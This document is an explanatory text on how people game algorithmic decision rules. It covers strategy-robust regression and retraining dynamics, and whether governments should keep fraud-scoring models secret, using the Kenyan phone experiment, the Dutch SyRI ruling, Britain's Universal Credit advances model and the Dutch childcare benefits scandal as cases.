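Suppose an office wants to pay each person an amount *y* equal to a single behaviour *x*, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An ordinary regression trained on people who have no reason to game the rule gives *x* a weight of 1 and makes no errors.

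Once people learn the rule, each shifts their behaviour by *g*β, where *g* = 1/*c* is their ease of manipulation. This raises their payment by *g*β². If *g* is 2 for everybody and the weight is 1, every payment rises by 2. The office lowers the fixed amount α by 2, and everyone again receives exactly the right sum, much as raising the cutoff from 50 to 60 restored correct decisions in the earlier example. When manipulation is equally easy for everyone, the office can therefore correct for it without losing accuracy, but people still waste effort, worth 1 per person here.

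Suppose instead that *g* is 1 for half the people and 3 for the other half, and is unrelated to *x*. The average is still 2, so the office still lowers α by 2. But half the payments have risen by 1 and half by 3, so half the people get 1 too little and the others 1 too much. No fixed amount can correct this, because the office doesn't know each person's *g*.

It can reduce the damage by giving *x* less weight. Once α has absorbed the average shift, a person's error is

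(1 − β)*x* − β²(*g* − average *g*)

Since *x* and *g* are unrelated, the average squared error, or loss, is

(1 − β)² + *v*β⁴

where *v* is the variance of *g*, which is 1 in this case. The first term is the cost of paying too little attention to real differences between people. The second is the cost of rewarding people for being good at gaming.

| Weight β | Real differences ignored | Uneven gaming | Total loss |
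|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The naive weight of 1 does no better than paying everyone the same (a weight of 0). The best weight, about 0.59, solves 2*v*β³ + β = 1. Because a person's gain from gaming grows with the square of the weight, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.59 removes 88% of the loss from uneven gaming.

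Björkegren and colleagues call a rule chosen in this way "strategy-robust". With many behaviours, the method shifts weight away from those that are easy to change, and easier for some people than for others. An office could instead drop the easily changed behaviours, but it would lose the information they carry about real differences between people. In the team's simulations, dropping them sometimes made predictions worse, and in extreme cases left the regression with no useful predictors.

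The example depends on *g* being unrelated to *x*. If the people who find gaming easiest also deserve the highest payments, gaming helps identify them, and Björkegren and colleagues show a simulated case in which it makes even an ordinary rule more accurate. This might apply to a lender if people with more technical skill tend to have higher incomes. In a benefit programme, the neediest people could easily be the ones who find it hardest to present themselves well, and the office would then have reason to cut the weight further.

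### The two rules with real payments

In the last weeks of the experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it "guessed" that they had a certain trait, such as being a high earner. The team randomly varied which trait the offer named, whether it revealed the formula, and whether an ordinary or a robust rule set the payment. Participants who saw the formula got it in plain words, with a calculator that showed what different amounts of calling and texting would earn.

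The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Both kinds of rule used at most three behaviours, partly so that people could read them on a small screen. The two rules for income, in shillings, are shown below.

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | 301 | 305 |
| Per call made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Per text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
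| Per text received | +0.065 | – |
| Per text sent or received in the evening | – | −0.121 |

The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls and puts much less on texts sent, which cost people little to change.

Across all the rules, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded when participants had seen its formula, compared with only 38.5% when they had to guess. People asked to act like a high earner apparently had the wrong idea of how high earners use a phone.

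Björkegren and colleagues measure accuracy by the root-mean-square error, which is roughly the typical gap in dollars between what a person received and what they should have received based on their actual trait. The table combines results for eight traits, including income, intelligence, marital status and technical skill.

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error if nobody games | $3.66 | $3.74 |
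| Actual error, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Predicted error, formula disclosed | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Actual error, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. If an office had switched to the robust rule when it disclosed its formula, its error would have risen by 9.3%, from $3.78 to $4.13. The $4.13 is 11% above the robust rule's own error when hidden. These percentages come from the October 2025 draft, and they still hold because the online appendix to the published article, dated August 2026, has the same actual errors.

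When the formula was disclosed, the robust rule's error was $0.51 lower than the ordinary rule's, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.021). For income alone, the gap was $0.19, which could easily be chance because each disclosed rule had fewer than 100 weekly observations. When the formula was hidden, the two rules did about equally well.

The size of the advantage probably isn't typical. Björkegren and colleagues chose traits partly because the ordinary and robust rules for them differed enough to be worth comparing, and they acknowledge that this favours rules that are sensitive to gaming. Among other mistakes, the software inverted part of the formula for gaming ability until late January 2020. This seems to have mattered little, because the median robust rule used in the experiment still had 90% of the improvement expected from the corrected version.

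Some participants had already been paid, in an earlier week, for a behaviour that later appeared in a disclosed rule. When the team excluded them, the robust rule still had a lower error than the ordinary one under disclosure, at $4.11 compared with $4.68. But the ordinary rule's error with the formula hidden rose from $3.78 to $5.12, so disclosure no longer appeared to do any harm. The $5.12 figure is imprecise and hard to reconcile with the earlier one. It covers 1,155 of the same 1,344 weekly observations, and removing a seventh of them can't raise the error that much if they all count equally. Presumably the average gives a few small groups a lot of weight. Whatever the reason, the evidence that robust rules do better once disclosed is stronger than the estimate of how much disclosure increases the error.

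The phone data was a weak predictor of income to begin with, as ten phone behaviours together explained less than 3% of the variation. Paying everyone the average would have increased the error for income by only about 1%, so an office that cared only about accuracy might not have used the phone data. Some other traits, such as how many texts a person had sent in their first week, must have been much easier to predict from phone use, and also much easier to fake.

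The team's model predicted the robust rule's error about right but overestimated the ordinary rule's error, predicting $7.78 when the actual figure was $4.64. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the method works mainly by avoiding rules that people could exploit heavily, and that it may not need very precise estimates of how hard each feature is to fake. That seems a fair reading of the figures. If so, the method would be easier to use elsewhere, since a rough idea of which features are easy to fake would provide much of the benefit.

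### Retraining, and why a stable rule isn't the best one

Most organisations don't measure manipulation costs. They wait for people to respond and then retrain. In the example with *v* = 1, the office starts with a weight of 1, people game it unevenly, and a regression on the new data finds that the behaviour has become a noisier guide. If the current weight is β, the next one is

1 / (1 + *v*β²)

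because the behaviour the office now observes has a variance of 1 + *v*β², of which only 1 reflects real differences. The weights run 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73 and so on, overshooting by less each time, and settle at about 0.68. The loss there is 0.32. This is far better than 1.00, but the office could have had 0.29 by choosing 0.59.

This is a small case of what computer scientists call performative prediction, in which acting on a prediction changes the data it was based on. The term comes from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and three co-authors, including Moritz Hardt, who also co-wrote *Strategic Classification*. A rule is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same rule. It is performatively optimal if no other rule would have a lower loss once people had responded. In the example, 0.68 is stable and 0.59 is optimal.

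The two differ because retraining treats people's current behaviour as fixed. Suppose an analyst at the office with the 0.68 rule proposes a weight of 0.59 and tests it on the latest data. The loss appears to be 0.33, slightly worse than the present 0.32, so the office rejects the change. But those data come from people responding to a weight of 0.68. If the office adopted 0.59, people would game less and the loss would fall to 0.29.

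Even an office that starts with the best rule, a weight of 0.59, can lose it by retraining. Retraining once on the data from that rule raises the weight to 0.74 and gives a loss of 0.37. The office would see that people were gaming less than before, conclude that the behaviour had become more trustworthy, and give it more weight. To keep the better rule, the office has to commit to it, as Jury does in the game that Hardt and colleagues describe.

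When gaming ability varies more, retraining may never settle. Near the stable weight, each round multiplies the remaining gap by −2*v*β³. Since *v*β³ equals 1 − β at the stable weight, the gap shrinks only if β is more than ½. The stable weight falls as *v* rises, reaching ½ when *v* is 4. When *v* is above 4, the office overshoots by more each round, unless it starts at exactly the stable weight.

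With *v* = 6.25, for example, the weights end up alternating between 0.8 and 0.2. There is little gaming in a round at 0.2, so the regression then gives a weight of 0.8, with an expected loss of 0.20. The actual loss is 2.60, more than twice what the office would lose by paying everyone the same. Retraining brings the weight back to 0.2 and the loss to 0.65, and the cycle repeats. A fixed weight of 0.37 would give a loss of about 0.51 every round.

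Björkegren and colleagues get similar swings in a simulation with three behaviours, where the ordinary rule was still alternating between two bad versions after 1,000 rounds. They chose the numbers in that simulation to make gaming matter a lot. A more informative simulation uses the costs they measured in Kenya. In that one, the retrained rule did almost as well as the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the rule ended up less accurate than if it had never been retrained. The same model overestimated how badly people would game the ordinary rules in the experiment, so it may overestimate the decline too.

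An office can dampen the swings by training on all the data it has collected, not only the latest round. In the appendix's simulation, this still took several rounds and produced a worse rule than the robust one. The example also assumes that the office eventually learns everyone's true *y*, which selective labels would prevent in a fraud office.

One clear advantage of retraining is that the office doesn't need to know anyone's manipulation costs. The robust rule is better only if the estimated costs are close enough to the real ones, and it's hard to say whether the estimates would be that accurate outside the experiment.

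### Small payments and no penalties

The average payment under the disclosed rules was under $4 a week. The draft compares this with a typical Kenyan digital loan of $4.80, so it is realistic for that market. But it is far less than the reward in Medicare Advantage, where one more condition can bring an insurer about $3,400 a year for a single patient. The formula *x* + *C*⁻¹β implies that doubling a reward doubles the gaming. This can fail when gaming has a start-up cost, such as buying software or hiring someone who knows the rules. Nobody pays that cost for $4, so the experiment could not show what happens when the reward is large enough to justify it.

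The participants also broke no rules and risked no punishment, so the experiment mostly measured the effort, phone charges and inconvenience of gaming the rule. Someone who reports false income to a tax office may be deterred mainly by the fear of being caught, which the experiment does not help to estimate.

The experiment also involved no organised gaming. Each participant faced a rule for a week, on one phone, and had little to gain from selling what they learned. Björkegren and colleagues mention a press report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. An estimate of how the average person responds to a slightly higher reward is of very little use for predicting what someone like that would do, or what the officials in Colombia who could alter thousands of files would do.

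The trial's short length also affects the measured loss from disclosure. The team made sure that nobody faced a hidden rule for a trait after seeing a disclosed one for the same trait, so the hidden rules mostly stayed secret. Real applicants can learn about a hidden formula by applying again, comparing notes or paying an adviser. If a formula is going to leak anyway, the loss from publishing it is smaller than the 23% suggests, because the secret version would have deteriorated too. The discussion of the Dutch and British cases covers what secrecy can achieve in theory and when it backfires.

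The experiment also tested only linear rules, which are among the simplest. With a linear formula, the reward for one more call is the same for everyone, so the response is easy to calculate. In a random forest like the one in Delhi, one more invoice might change nothing for one firm and a great deal for another, and there is no simple equivalent of *C*⁻¹β. The general approach can cover such models in principle.

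Gaming can also become easier after the office has measured how easy it is. Suppose the office in the example uses the best weight, 0.59, and then a new tool makes gaming twice as easy for everyone, so that *g* becomes 2 for half the people and 6 for the rest. The loss rises from 0.29 to 1.14, which is worse than paying everyone the same. Nearly half of this loss arises because the fixed part of the payment is now too generous. If the office notices that average payments have risen and lowers the fixed part, the loss falls to about 0.65. To reduce it further, the office would have to measure *g* again and choose a smaller weight.

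Measuring these costs is harder for a government than for researchers with a phone app, because a tax office can hardly pay firms to file false invoices to see how many they would file. A cheaper option is to ask people to guess. The team asked 13 experts and 158 online workers how much Kenyan phone users would change various behaviours for a given reward. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured ones. Even so, in a simulation for income, a rule based on these guesses cut the expected error under disclosure from $3.88 to $3.64, close to the $3.59 achieved with measured costs. The guesses didn't help for intelligence, but even the measured costs improved that result by only about a cent.

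## Keeping the score secret in the Netherlands and Britain

Colombian officials falsified scores on a large scale after they learned the formula, and disclosing the ordinary rule in the Kenyan experiment raised its error by 23%. Governments often cite the risk of such gaming when they refuse to publish a fraud score. The Dutch government did so for a system that linked official records, and the British government did so for a model that scores requests for benefit advances. Both cases provide better evidence of the drawbacks of secrecy than of how much gaming it prevents.

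### SyRI's hidden indicators

SyRI (short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*) linked records from different parts of the Dutch state to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. It was separate from the risk scoring in the country's childcare benefits scandal. SyRI gained a legal basis in 2014, but Dutch agencies had by then been linking files for years. In a project that began in 2005, officials used water consumption figures to check the living situations of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities.

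The Hague District Court (2020) described how SyRI worked when it ruled on whether the system was lawful. Public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax office, asked the social affairs minister to run a project. They could draw on 17 categories of data, including tax, housing, debts, education and benefits. A separate agency replaced names and addresses with codes, linked the files and ran them through a risk model. It decoded the records the model flagged and passed them to government analysts, who decided which ones deserved an investigation. The minister then sent a risk report on each person they selected to the bodies that had requested the project. Nobody had to tell the people concerned, and a report could stay on a register for two years.

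According to the state, the model gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged anyone whose total reached a cutoff. Legislators had seen a few examples, such as benefit recipients who registered at different addresses but lived together, or a bank balance that grew very fast within a year. A rare circumstance isn't necessarily suspicious, so it matters how officials validated the indicators. The state said the indicators had proved effective in practice but gave the court no way to check. It also described the model as a simple decision tree, not a self-learning system, which the court couldn't verify either. The state withheld the model because, it said, citizens could adjust their conduct to it.

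The campaign groups that brought the case argued that SyRI's projects had produced no results. The court said that human rights law did not require the state to prove effectiveness beforehand, so it rejected the argument without deciding what SyRI had found. It noted that 22 projects had used SyRI or a forerunner between 2008 and 2014, and that five more had started since 2015, but the number of projects does not show how much fraud they detected.

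### What the court objected to

The Hague District Court accepted that fraud cost the state large sums, including €153 million in social security, and said that the government should use new technology against it. But Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, requires a fair balance between the purpose of a measure and its intrusion on privacy. The court ruled that the SyRI legislation failed this test because outsiders could not sufficiently see or verify how the system worked.

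Because the model was secret, people could hardly defend themselves against a risk report, and the court couldn't tell whether the model discriminated. Officials had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the campaign groups argued that extra checks there would find extra irregularities and so confirm the district's reputation. The state pointed out that analysts reviewed every flag, but their method was secret too. The court also objected that the law allowed almost any kind of personal data into the system, with no independent review before a project began.

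The court objected that the law offered neither insight into the model nor other legal safeguards to make up for the lack of it. It did not create a general duty to publish fraud models, and it refused to order the state to hand over the models from two projects, noting that the campaigners could seek them through the administrative courts. A system with secret indicators and a strong independent inspector might therefore have survived, though the court didn't have to decide that question.

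The court drew on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people who is processing their data and why, and to assess the impact of high-risk processing. With some exceptions, it also bans fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. The court found that a risk report had a significant effect even when no penalty followed. It did not decide whether the analysts' review was enough to put SyRI outside the ban, or whether SyRI broke any other specific GDPR rule.

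The state's argument was also in tension with European human rights law, which requires the legal basis for an intrusion to be clear enough for people to regulate their conduct by it. The state was withholding the indicators so that people could not adjust their conduct to them. The requirement applies to the law, but not necessarily to every indicator in a model, and the court left the point undecided.

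### Guessing at a hidden cutoff

The Dutch argument works best if people who don't know a rule leave their features alone. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, assume instead that people guess the rule from the results of others they know, then respond to their guess. The agency uses a rule designed for people who know it exactly. The "price of opacity" is the accuracy it loses by hiding that rule:

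err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

Here *f* is the real rule and *f̂* is what people believe the rule to be. The first term is the error rate when people respond to *f̂*, and the second is the error rate when they respond to *f*.

The earlier example with a payment of 10 shows how this works. The right cutoff is 50, and each added point costs 1, so people will add up to 10 points. Suppose 1% of people start at each point from 0 to 100, and everyone makes the same guess.

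| Real cutoff | Cutoff people believe in | Eligible people refused | Ineligible people paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 (published) | 0% | 0% |
| 60 | 58 | 10% | 0% |
| 60 | 62 | 2% | 0% |
| 50 | 50 (published) | 0% | 10% |
| 50 | 48 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 52 | 0% | 8% |

The second row shows the harm done when people guess that the cutoff is 58 and it is actually 60. Those who start between 48 and 58 raise their scores to 58 and still fail, while those between 58 and 60 think they already pass and do nothing. The agency therefore refuses every eligible person who started below 60. The guessed and actual rules give different results for only 2% of scores, but the mistake changes the result for 10% of people because so many of them aim for 58.

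Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding the rule must reduce accuracy if the share of people whose result changes in this way is more than twice the published rule's error rate. Hiding the rule can correct a result only where the published rule would have been wrong, so the share of people with corrected results can't exceed that error rate. Corrections therefore make up less than half of the changes, and the rest are new mistakes. In the second row, the published rule makes no mistakes, so all the changes are harmful.

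The lower half of the table shows why an agency might still prefer secrecy. If it hasn't raised its cutoff to allow for gaming, publishing the rule lets in everyone above 40. Hiding the rule helps, and if claimants guess the cutoff slightly too low, the problem disappears. Ghalme and colleagues also note that a simple hidden rule can sometimes beat the best published one.

The researchers tested the idea on 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper, with simulated responses. Hiding a gaming-resistant rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants could learn from only a few others, and by about 4 points even when each could learn from 4,096. Applicants with few contacts suffered most. One would have got a loan on her true details, but nearly everyone she could learn from had been turned down, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and lost the loan.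 The network of contacts and the loan data were real, but the test used the site's own risk scores as the correct answers, so it can't show how many good borrowers a real lender would lose.

These results apply more directly to eligibility scores than to fraud detectors. An eligible person may have to raise their score to pass a stricter cutoff, but an honest claimant usually does nothing about a fraud score and may not know it exists. The lower half of the table is probably the better guide to a detector like SyRI. It gives the Dutch state's argument some support, but only as long as the people who want to cheat keep guessing badly.

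### Better detection as an alternative to secrecy

An agency that explains its rule can also make lying harder. Barsotti, Koçer and Santos, in *Transparency, Detection and Imitation in Strategic Classification*, simulate a bank and 100 people who each have a real value, such as income, and a declared one. The bank sees only the declared value. After a refusal, people can improve the real value, exaggerate the declared one or do some of each. In one version of the model, a person chooses the mix that maximises

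(1 − *d*) − 3*a* − 1.5*s* − 4.5*d*

where *a* is the real improvement, *s* the exaggeration and *d* the chance of detection. The benefit of approval is 1, and someone whom the bank catches loses it and pays a penalty.

For example, a person with a real value of 0.4 who knows that the cutoff is 0.5 can improve honestly, which is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.70, or exaggerate by 0.1. If detection is weak, with *d* = *s*³, the exaggeration has a one in 1,000 chance of discovery and is worth about 0.84, so the person lies. If detection is stronger, with *d* = *s*, the chance is one in ten and the lie is worth only 0.30, so the person improves honestly despite knowing the cutoff.

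In the full simulation, too, precise explanations led the bank to approve more people who would not repay when detection was weak. Vague explanations reduced such approvals because some people overestimated the cutoff and gave up, while others fell short of it. When detection was effective, precise explanations did not increase such approvals.

Imitation also reduced wrong approvals. People near the cutoff exaggerated less because they copied others who were too far from it to bother. But Barsotti and colleagues assume that the bank never retrains its rule and that imitators follow the average behaviour of a random group. People who share tricks copy whatever worked, as the Colombian officials presumably did when they reused answers, and that kind of imitation would probably make gaming worse.

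### The British model for benefit advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance, a loan that covers their costs until the first payment. By the end of 2019, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had identified 97,780 suspected cases of advance fraud, which it valued at £98 million to £147 million. As part of its response, DWP has used a machine-learning model since May 2022 to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

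An employee reviews each high-risk request and decides whether to pay, without knowing that the model picked it. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an assessment of the model's fairness, says that employees also review a random sample of low-risk requests. The department can therefore learn about frauds the model misses, which the Delhi tax office could not do from its own inspections.

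The DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective as random selection, but this doesn't show how often its flags are correct. If 2% of all requests are fraudulent, about 6% of the flagged ones are. If 20% are fraudulent, 58% of the flagged ones are. The DWP's description of the comparison is also unclear. It says the sample comb ​ines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half of the sample were high-risk, the model could be at most twice as effective as random selection from it, so the department presumably weighted the results or sampled both groups at the same rate.

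The harm to most honest people seems small. Flagged requests that staff approved had a median delay of one day, though the median doesn't show how long the longest waits were.

The model's direct savings are small too. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the department's top official put them at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused. The official also told Parliament that the department's wider controls had indirectly prevented far more fraud. The model's direct catches therefore can't explain most of the fall in advance fraud since 2019, although the department says the model contributed to it.

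### Unequal referrals

The fairness assessment covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. The first two columns below show how often the model referred each group and how often staff then refused the advance, both relative to a comparison group. The last column is their product, the relative number of refusals per request scored.

| Group (compared with) | Referrals | Share of referrals refused | Refusals per request |
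|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| Aged 25–34 (35–44) | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.4 |
| Aged 45–54 (35–44) | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Couples (single people) | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

People aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as people aged 35 to 44, but their referrals were much less likely to be right. The DWP acknowledged that the model was not working as well as it expected for older groups and decided to retrain it. (People over 65 had an even larger disparity, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.)

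The result for non-UK nationals is harder to judge. Their referrals ended in refusal about as often as those of UK nationals. But if the staff's decisions were right, an honest non-UK national was still at least 2.27 times as likely to face a check as an honest UK national.

The department counted the result for couples as good because both their figures were below 1. That seems too generous, since the model referred couples almost as often as single people but found only a fifth as many frauds per request, which suggests that it overestimated the risk of their requests.

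All these figures count a refusal as fraud. Staff make mistakes, and the model learns from past decisions, so a bias in those decisions could both shape the model and make it look accurate. An internal DWP data protection assessment recognised the risk that the training data contained "socially constructed biases". Age was the only legally protected characteristic the department could test, because too few of the people referred had answered its optional equality questions.

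### What the DWP withheld

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, discloses that the model is a classifier trained on past outcomes and that a person makes every decision. It withholds 17 fields under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects the prevention and detection of crime. The withheld fields include the model's structure, training data and data-sharing agreements, but also its name, version number and how often the department uses it.

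The department withholds details because, it says, they would help fraudsters learn what it checks. Its data protection assessment gives the same reason for not consulting the public. In *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor*, a tribunal case about access to such assessments, the department argued that they describe the specific data it uses, its techniques and its controls. The Information Commissioner had already upheld its refusal to release them, according to Local Government Lawyer.

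The best case for this position rests on organised fraud. A gang that submits 500 requests sees 500 results, while an ordinary claimant sees one, so the gang will learn a hidden rule much faster. If the rule were published, the gang could exploit it immediately and on a large scale, without any testing. Hiding the rule forces the gang to spend time on each attempt and gives investigators a chance to notice the pattern. Secrecy is also more useful when a model relies on features that are easy to fake, such as answers on an online form. An agency that publishes how much weight such an answer carries may have to stop using it, even if it was a good sign of fraud.

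But the gang's advantage also limits what secrecy can achieve, because the people best able to exploit a rule are the most likely to work it out. The direct financial stake was also modest. If publication had made the model useless, the department would have lost less than £1.7 million a year in direct savings, though it could have lost more if publication had exposed its other controls or weakened deterrence.

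Secrecy also hid errors. The department at first reported that its fairness analysis raised no immediate concerns but did not publish the results, which the legal charity Public Law Project criticised in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. After the charity obtained an analysis through a freedom of information request, Computer Weekly reported significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department published detailed figures in July 2025, along with the decision to retrain. It describes retraining as routine, so public pressure may not have caused that decision, but outsiders needed the figures to question the earlier reassurance.

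The argument for secrecy is much stronger for some facts than for others. A list of features and weights could show a fraudster what to change. A fraudster could learn at most the odds of a check from the number of requests referred each year, but anyone could combine that number with the 7,000 refusals to estimate how many flags were wrong. The transparency record omits both under the same exemption. Trendall also reports the Public Law Project's point that people can complain to a regulator about a refused freedom of information request but have no equivalent route for a redacted transparency record. Government guidance requires these records, but the law does not.

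### Private review and the position in 2026

Independent reviewers can examine a model without publishing it. In 2026 the IMA, a public body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked at classified information about the advances model and visited the department. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model and concludes that the safeguards are effective.

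This is better evidence than the department's word alone, and it tells fraudsters almost nothing useful. But a model that doesn't use nationality can still refer non-UK nationals more often if it uses other features that are more common among them. The 2.27 in the fairness assessment is a measured difference in results, so the absence of nationality from the inputs doesn't refute it. Since the details remain classified, outsiders can't judge how closely the reviewers checked for indirect effects of this kind.

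In July 2026, the department also wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about the model's effectiveness, and the committee published the letter on 3 September. The following month, a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals had proved right, and how the results differed between groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures. It stated that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This could be true even if the advances model is still running, because that model sends advance requests to be checked before payment, and the department may not count that check as a fraud investigation.

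## Wrongful fraud accusations in Dutch benefits

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority, which also pays benefits, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or made them repay everything over small mistakes. In this childcare benefits scandal, suspicion could leave an honest family owing tens of thousands of euros, whereas honest people flagged by Britain's advances model typically waited a day for their money.

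Much of the damage in the affair came from what officials and judges did once a parent was under suspicion, though people often blame a discriminatory algorithm. A machine-learning model did help choose which parents to check. Two Dutch cities also built models to look for errors in welfare claims, and journalists obtained enough material on both to show more precisely what a model can get wrong.

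### Fraud by agencies and a gang

Dutch parents who work or study can claim between a third and 96% of the cost of registered childcare, depending on their income, and must pay the rest. In the years after the benefit began, some childminding agencies claimed it for parents without asking them for their share. One agency, De Appelbloesem, gave formal contracts to grandparents who would otherwise have babysat for free, so that the state would pay for the care. It did not tell parents that they legally owed part of the bill. Its director went to prison for forgery and fraud, but the tax authority demanded the money back from the parents.

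As in Colombia, intermediaries gamed the system, but in the Netherlands the families had to pay. In 2010 the lower house of parliament asked the government to pursue the agencies instead, and the minister replied that the law didn't allow it.

Another scheme turned benefit fraud into a national issue in 2013. A gang had been bringing Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register briefly at an address and claim health and housing allowances. The tax authority paid first and checked later, when the claimants had already left. More than 800 people received about €4 million in this way over six years.

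Parliament demanded stricter fraud prevention. The government set up a fraud team of senior officials, which created a unit to look for agencies that helped people cheat. The government also expected tougher enforcement to bring in more than it cost, so recovered money counted as success. But it is much easier to recover money from a family with a job, a fixed address and children in childcare than from someone who has left the country.

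### From suspicion to full repayment

The unit's best-known case involved Dadim, an agency in Eindhoven that the local government had received warnings about in 2011. A judge ruled in 2012 that nobody had found fraud, and visits to 16 of its childminders in 2013 found none either. In April 2014 the tax authority nevertheless classified 317 of Dadim's clients, almost all of them dual nationals, as fraudsters.

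Officials assumed that 80% of a suspect agency's clients were fraudulent. They had no figures to support this, and even if they had been right, treating every client as a fraudster would have punished 20 innocent families in every 100. The unit's investigations harmed an estimated 2,200 families. Officials referred only 200 people to prosecutors, who obtained 15 convictions and eight settlements. These numbers do not support the 80% figure, although fraud does not always lead to a conviction.

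The repayment rule made each accusation far more expensive for parents. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the state covers 90%, or €10,800. The parents should pay the remaining €1,200 but pay only €900. Their actual costs are €11,700, which entitles them to €10,530, so a proportionate correction would be €270. The tax authority would instead have demanded the whole €10,800.

A larger debt could also mean harsher collection. Normally, people who owed the tax authority money repaid what they could for two years, after which the authority treated the rest as irrecoverable. Parents labelled as having acted with "deliberate intent or gross negligence" could not use this arrangement. An internal memo from 2016 recommended applying the label automatically to anyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit, though it is unclear whether staff did so. Under that policy, the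 parents in the example would have received the label if they owed €10,800, but not if they owed €270.

Parents who objected had little chance of success. The benefits law had no hardship clause, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld full repayment for years. In October 2019 it reversed its position and ruled that the tax authority had the power to consider whether a demand was proportionate. The judges reinterpreted the existing law, so part of the harm came from how courts and officials had previously read it.

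The tax authority had also received warnings in 2017. One of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, reported that it was acting unlawfully, and the National Ombudsman recommended compensating the Dadim parents. The affair became widely known only through press reports in September 2018, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

### What the model added

The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports describes the model as one way the tax authority selected parents for investigation, but says the extent of its role "remains unclear". The Dutch Data Protection Authority and the Dutch press criticised the model for using inputs such as income and whether a claimant was a Dutch national.

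A parent's nationality has no bearing on whether a childcare bill is correct. If being foreign raised the score, an honest foreign parent was more likely to face a check than an honest Dutch one. The state pays a larger share of the bill for poorer families, so if a low income raised the score, officials were more likely to check the families who would have the most to repay.

But the Dadim families came under suspicion because of their agency, and officials could accuse them without any individual score. The criteria that the state now uses to decide who was a victim also mostly describe the conduct of officials. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), assessors look for five signs of bias against a parent:

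- officials stopped the benefit without an individual assessment
- they asked for too many documents
- they ran a "zero tolerance" investigation
- they did not ask for more information when something was missing
- they cut or refused the benefit over the slightest irregularity

Any of these could happen to a parent, whether the model had picked them or a tip had. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, an automated calculation produced the debts.

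The example with the €270 error shows roughly what different reforms could have achieved. Halving the number of honest parents the model flagged would have halved the harm that resulted from its flags. A proportionate repayment rule would have cut this family's debt by 97.5%, however it came under suspicion. An unbiased model would have spread repayment demands more evenly between nationalities without reducing the size of any demand.

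The discrimination still matters. In 2020 the Data Protection Authority called the benefits office's methods unlawful, discriminatory and improper. It criticized the office's wider use of nationality data as well as the model. Choosing whom to check by nationality is wrong in itself, even when the check finds nothing and the family loses nothing.

### Compensation in 2026

An early estimate put the number of wrongly accused parents at about 26,000. By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of official answers to the lower house. Nearly 70,000 parents had gone through a full assessment. An initial quick check had missed 14,805 of the eventual victims, about a third.

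Recognised victims receive at least €30,000. About 60% received exactly this minimum after their full assessment, and the average was about €40,400. The whole recovery operation, which also covers debts and other support, had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. That is more than 1,700 times the amount taken in the Bulgarian scheme, though the scheme was only part of the fraud that prompted the crackdown.

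Many parents also suffered losses that the basic payment doesn't cover, such as a lost home or business. More than 20,000 had claimed for such losses by June 2026. Palmen, the lawyer who gave the warning in 2017, is now the state secretary in charge and wants to finish compensating everyone by the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that SGH, the foundation handling many of these claims, completes about 300 a month but needs to reach at least 675.

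Court orders have done little to speed up the recovery office's decisions. By the end of 2025, judges had set the office 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it had missed 14,083 of them.

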